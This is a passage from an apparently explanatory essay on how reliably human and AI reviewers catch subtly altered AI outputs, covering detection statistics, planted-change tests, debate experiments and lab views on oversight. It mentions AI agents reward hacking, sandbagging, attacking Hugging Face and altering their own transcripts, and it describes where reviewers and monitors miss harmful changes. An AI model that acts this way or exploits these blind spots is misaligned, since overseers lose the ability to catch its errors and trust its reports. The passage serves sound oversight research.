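If a reviewer catches only half of the altered outputs, a developer who ignores the misses would report that at most 0.3% of outputs are altered, when the review supports a limit of only 0.6%. For a system that writes a million outputs, the developer would report at most 3,000 altered outputs when there could be up to 6,000.

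If a reviewer flags none of 1,000 outputs, that should also raise doubts about the hit rate. A reviewer with a 5% false alarm rate would wrongly flag about 50 of 1,000 sound outputs, so the chance of flagging none is practically zero. For a 50% chance of flagging none, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.07%. A reviewer that reluctant to flag probably misses more real changes too. With a d′ of 1.9, the hit rate would be about 10%, and the upper bound on the share of outputs with changed meaning would be about 3%.

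More often, "clean" means that someone checked the flags and dismissed them all. The hit rate in the formula, d, must then be the share of changes that are both flagged and confirmed. If the first reviewer catches 60% of changes and the person checking the flags confirms 60% of those, d is 0.36 and the bound after 1,000 outputs is 0.8%.

The number n should include only outputs that somebody read. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment in which people had ten minutes to check each of 12 court files against a list of requirements. When time ran out, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. That rule may work in an experiment, but in a safety review it would count unread material as clean. The sample must also resemble the outputs people will rely on, since a clean review of ordinary questions gives no bound for unusual ones.

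### Measuring reviewers with planted changes

A developer can't work out the hit rate from ordinary review records, so it has to plant changes while reviewers work as they normally would. In the study of scores for educational videos, Dong and colleagues told raters to verify the AI's scores and not copy them, but didn't tell them that some scores were false. The false scores looked the same as the others, and the researchers could also measure false alarms because 80 of the scores were correct.

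Someone could take outputs that several people have already checked, change a few words in some of them, and mix the altered versions into the reviewers' normal queue. The altered outputs should be rare, so that reviewers don't start to expect them, and the developer has to remove them before anyone uses them.

The measured hit rate is uncertain. If a reviewer catches 50 of 100 planted changes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%. Using the lower end in the formula raises the bound for 1,000 clean outputs from 0.6% to about 0.74%. Testing with more planted changes would narrow the interval.

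Planting the wrong kind of change causes a larger error. In one translation study, raters with MQM experience marked 76% of planted nonsense phrases. If a reviewer caught 76% of nonsense phrases but only 30% of dropped exceptions, and flagged nothing in 1,000 outputs, the upper bound would be 0.4% for the rate of nonsense phrases and 1% for the rate of dropped exceptions. A developer worried about dropped exceptions therefore has to plant dropped exceptions. This kind of test can't cover types of change that nobody has thought of.

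Researchers also test AI reviewers with misbehaviour they have arranged. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, had language models search logs of AI agents. Some logs showed reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) and others showed sandbagging (hiding an ability). Researchers had typically produced the sandbagging by telling a model to sabotage its task and then deleting the instruction from the log. At a 5% false alarm rate, the strongest AI reviewers caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. If misbehaviour were rare, that false alarm rate would mean about 500 false alarms in 10,000 logs.

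### People judging answers beyond their own knowledge

Planting changes to test raters works only where someone knows the right answer. Researchers have tested people on harder material by choosing questions whose answers the researchers know but the judges mostly don't.

- Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o with access to scientific sources argued for opposite answers. In others, a single copy argued for an answer that was right about half the time. Judges could ask questions over three rounds.
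- Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for five versions of an experiment on little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic airliners. About half started with a false general belief about their topic. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments, in three turns of up to 100 words per side.
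- Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people four questions each about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question a model that they knew was right most of the time. Its own answer was right for three of the four questions. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers.

| Experiment | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
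|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Recchia and colleagues | Conversation with the model | 55% (both groups) | 69% |
| Recchia and colleagues | The same, after arguments for both answers | 55% (both groups) | 73% |

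Debate did better than a single adviser in both experiments that compared them. In Rahman's sessions, judges agreed with a single adviser 84% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. As detectors of a wrong adviser, they had a hit rate of 37% and a false alarm rate of 16%, which gives a d′ of about 0.7. Thurstone's formula predicts that judges with the same sensitivity would be right 68% of the time if they could compare two arguments, which is close to the 70% they reached after debates. Debate may therefore have helped mainly by giving judges both sides to compare, without making them much better at recognising a bad argument. The formula is only a rough guide, because judges also had their own knowledge and could ask questions.

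Recchia's first experiment gives similar figures. Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had answered wrongly beforehand, and 72 of them (37.5%) still got it right. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they rejected about 18% of the model's right answers, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. This overstates how well they detected errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model itself switched to the right answer during the conversation. Accepting every answer would have given a higher overall accuracy, 75%, but caught none of the errors. People who had read arguments for both answers did better where the model was wrong, though not significantly better overall.

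More time and internet access did not fix this. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. One question asked which of two Lojban sentences means "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The sentences differ in one word, which the model translated as "cry" in one sentence and "scream" in the other. Participants answered 74% correctly, or 73% if the model also gave them a list of research suggestions. The model alone was right on 75%, and ten people who worked without it averaged 73%. After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people counted any support for part of an answer as support for its conclusion.

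The gain in accuracy looks larger in Carro's debates than in Rahman's, but Carro's judges started below 50%, partly because so many of them held a false belief. Guessing at random after the debate would have raised their accuracy to 50% on average. The percentages match 53 of 92 judges being right after the debate, and guessing would produce at least that many right answers about 9% of the time. The result is good evidence that debate moved judges away from false beliefs, but weaker evidence that it taught them to recognise true ones.

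Combining judges' votes helped more than having judges talk. When Carro and colleagues weighted each judge's vote by confidence, groups were right 65.3% of the time after debates. In the groups that discussed the debate, accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Confidence also helped identify correct judgements. Those made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but they were only 28% of the total. In Rahman's experiment, judges with high confidence were overconfident even after debates.

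Neither experiment tested whether people can follow an argument that is far beyond them. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), an earlier study with human judges, warns that if both sides use their best strategy, their arguments might be too complex for the judge, and the debate would then end in a stalemate.

### Whether human comparison can carry oversight of capable models

The case against relying on human comparison has four premises:

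1. People miss many subtle changes of meaning.
2. A subtle change can do serious harm.
3. As models become more capable, they write more text on subjects that reviewers know less about, and they write it more persuasively.
4. Training on human approval can favour the errors that people miss.

If all four are true, human comparison alone can't show that a capable model's outputs are safe.

There is strong evidence that people miss subtle changes, but most of it comes from translation and reading experiments. Reviewers who know that a single word could matter may do better. The premise that training makes errors harder to notice is less secure, since critics have challenged the main experiment on it. The argument would still hold without that premise, because missed changes can be harmful even if training doesn't make them more common.

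Many harms are not subtle. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and nobody needed to spot a swapped auxiliary verb in their messages to see that something was wrong. Human review is well suited to failures like this, if somebody reads the right transcript. It is harder to rely on for the deletion rule, where the harm depends on the three missing words. How much a missed change matters also depends on what happens next. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a system is safe, requires that the system's setting can tolerate some errors. A wrong figure in a draft that others will check is easier to tolerate than a wrong dose in a leaflet.

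Another reply is that repeated behaviour shows up in averages, even if reviewers miss most individual cases. If a share q of outputs is altered, reviewers with hit rate h and false alarm rate f will flag a share

f + q(h − f)

The table assumes that reviewers have a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5%. It shows how many outputs they must read from each of two models, one altered and one unaltered, before the difference between the models is twice its standard error.

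| Share of outputs altered | Share flagged | Outputs needed from each model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | – |
| 10% | 10.5% | about 190 |
| 1% | 5.55% | about 13,000 |
| 0.1% | 5.055% | about 1.3 million |

This reply works well for common behaviour. Hall and Thompson similarly consider AI reviewers extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not feasible where someone must catch nearly every case. For rare changes, the method needs too many outputs, and a small change in the false alarm rate can distort the result. If the new model's bolder style raised that rate from 5% to 5.5%, the effect would look almost the same as altering 1% of its outputs. Averaging also reveals the problem too late if the first case does the harm.

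*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers, champion debaters and other people in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, apparently because they could supply more information faster. After coaching, human experts were as persuasive as an AI limited to human speed and length. The experiments measured persuasion but didn't test whether people could tell true arguments from false ones. Still, the finding suggests that short outputs might be safer to judge than long ones, because they give the reviewer fewer claims to check.

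The most promising reply is that people can check evidence instead of prose. A reviewer who can run a model's tests doesn't have to judge whether its account of them sounds right. Critiques can help in the same way, by pointing reviewers to one passage so they don't have to search a long text. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studied debates about code and logic with AI judges. According to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the results, most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. The post advises developers to find out whether the judge verifies what the critic says or simply trusts it.

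Evidence helps only if people use it to look for errors. Recchia's freelancers could use the whole internet and still became more confident in wrong answers. Reviewers would probably do better if they decided beforehand what result would count against the answer. The evidence must also be genuine, and reviewers can't assume it is when agents have altered their own transcripts.

These replies support a smaller but still useful role for human comparison. Raters can catch obvious failures, measure common ones, and settle questions that someone has narrowed to a passage or a test. The argument against relying on comparison alone to rule out rare, harmful changes of wording still holds.

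### What laboratories and evaluators say about human review

People who build and test AI systems increasingly describe unaided human judgement as a weak point. The UK government's AI Security Institute gives the example of a judge who can't tell from reading a program whether or how it will run. It says its research in this area aims to reduce harder problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably.

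Some researchers choose problems that don't need a human verdict. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop ways to reduce faults such as deception in other models. They consider this work comparatively safe to automate because a benchmark, "not a fallible human", determines whether a fix works. They warn that on tasks without such a benchmark, flawed human judgement could let an automated researcher's errors pass.

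METR had no benchmark for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Hall and Thompson quote METR's warnings that the AI agents doing the analysis may have made errors that nobody caught, and that one model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. A human who relied on that model's summaries would get an account sympathetic to the agent and would not see what it left out. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) of Transluce proposes an AI assistant that turns a question about a model into a testable criterion and produces data to answer it. People would then need good reason to trust the data, but they would no longer have to judge the model by its prose.

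Researchers disagree about the limits of such methods. In an August 2026 debate, published by gustaf (2026) in *Transcript*, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that current human institutions probably cannot align superhuman AI. Geoffrey Irving, one of the originators of the AI debate method, signalled strong disagreement.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) considers a method that would work if people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, even when nobody knows which ones. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could verify ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known right answer. Planted changes partly solve this problem, because researchers know the right answers and can measure how often people are wrong. Applying that error rate to other questions means assuming that people find them no harder.
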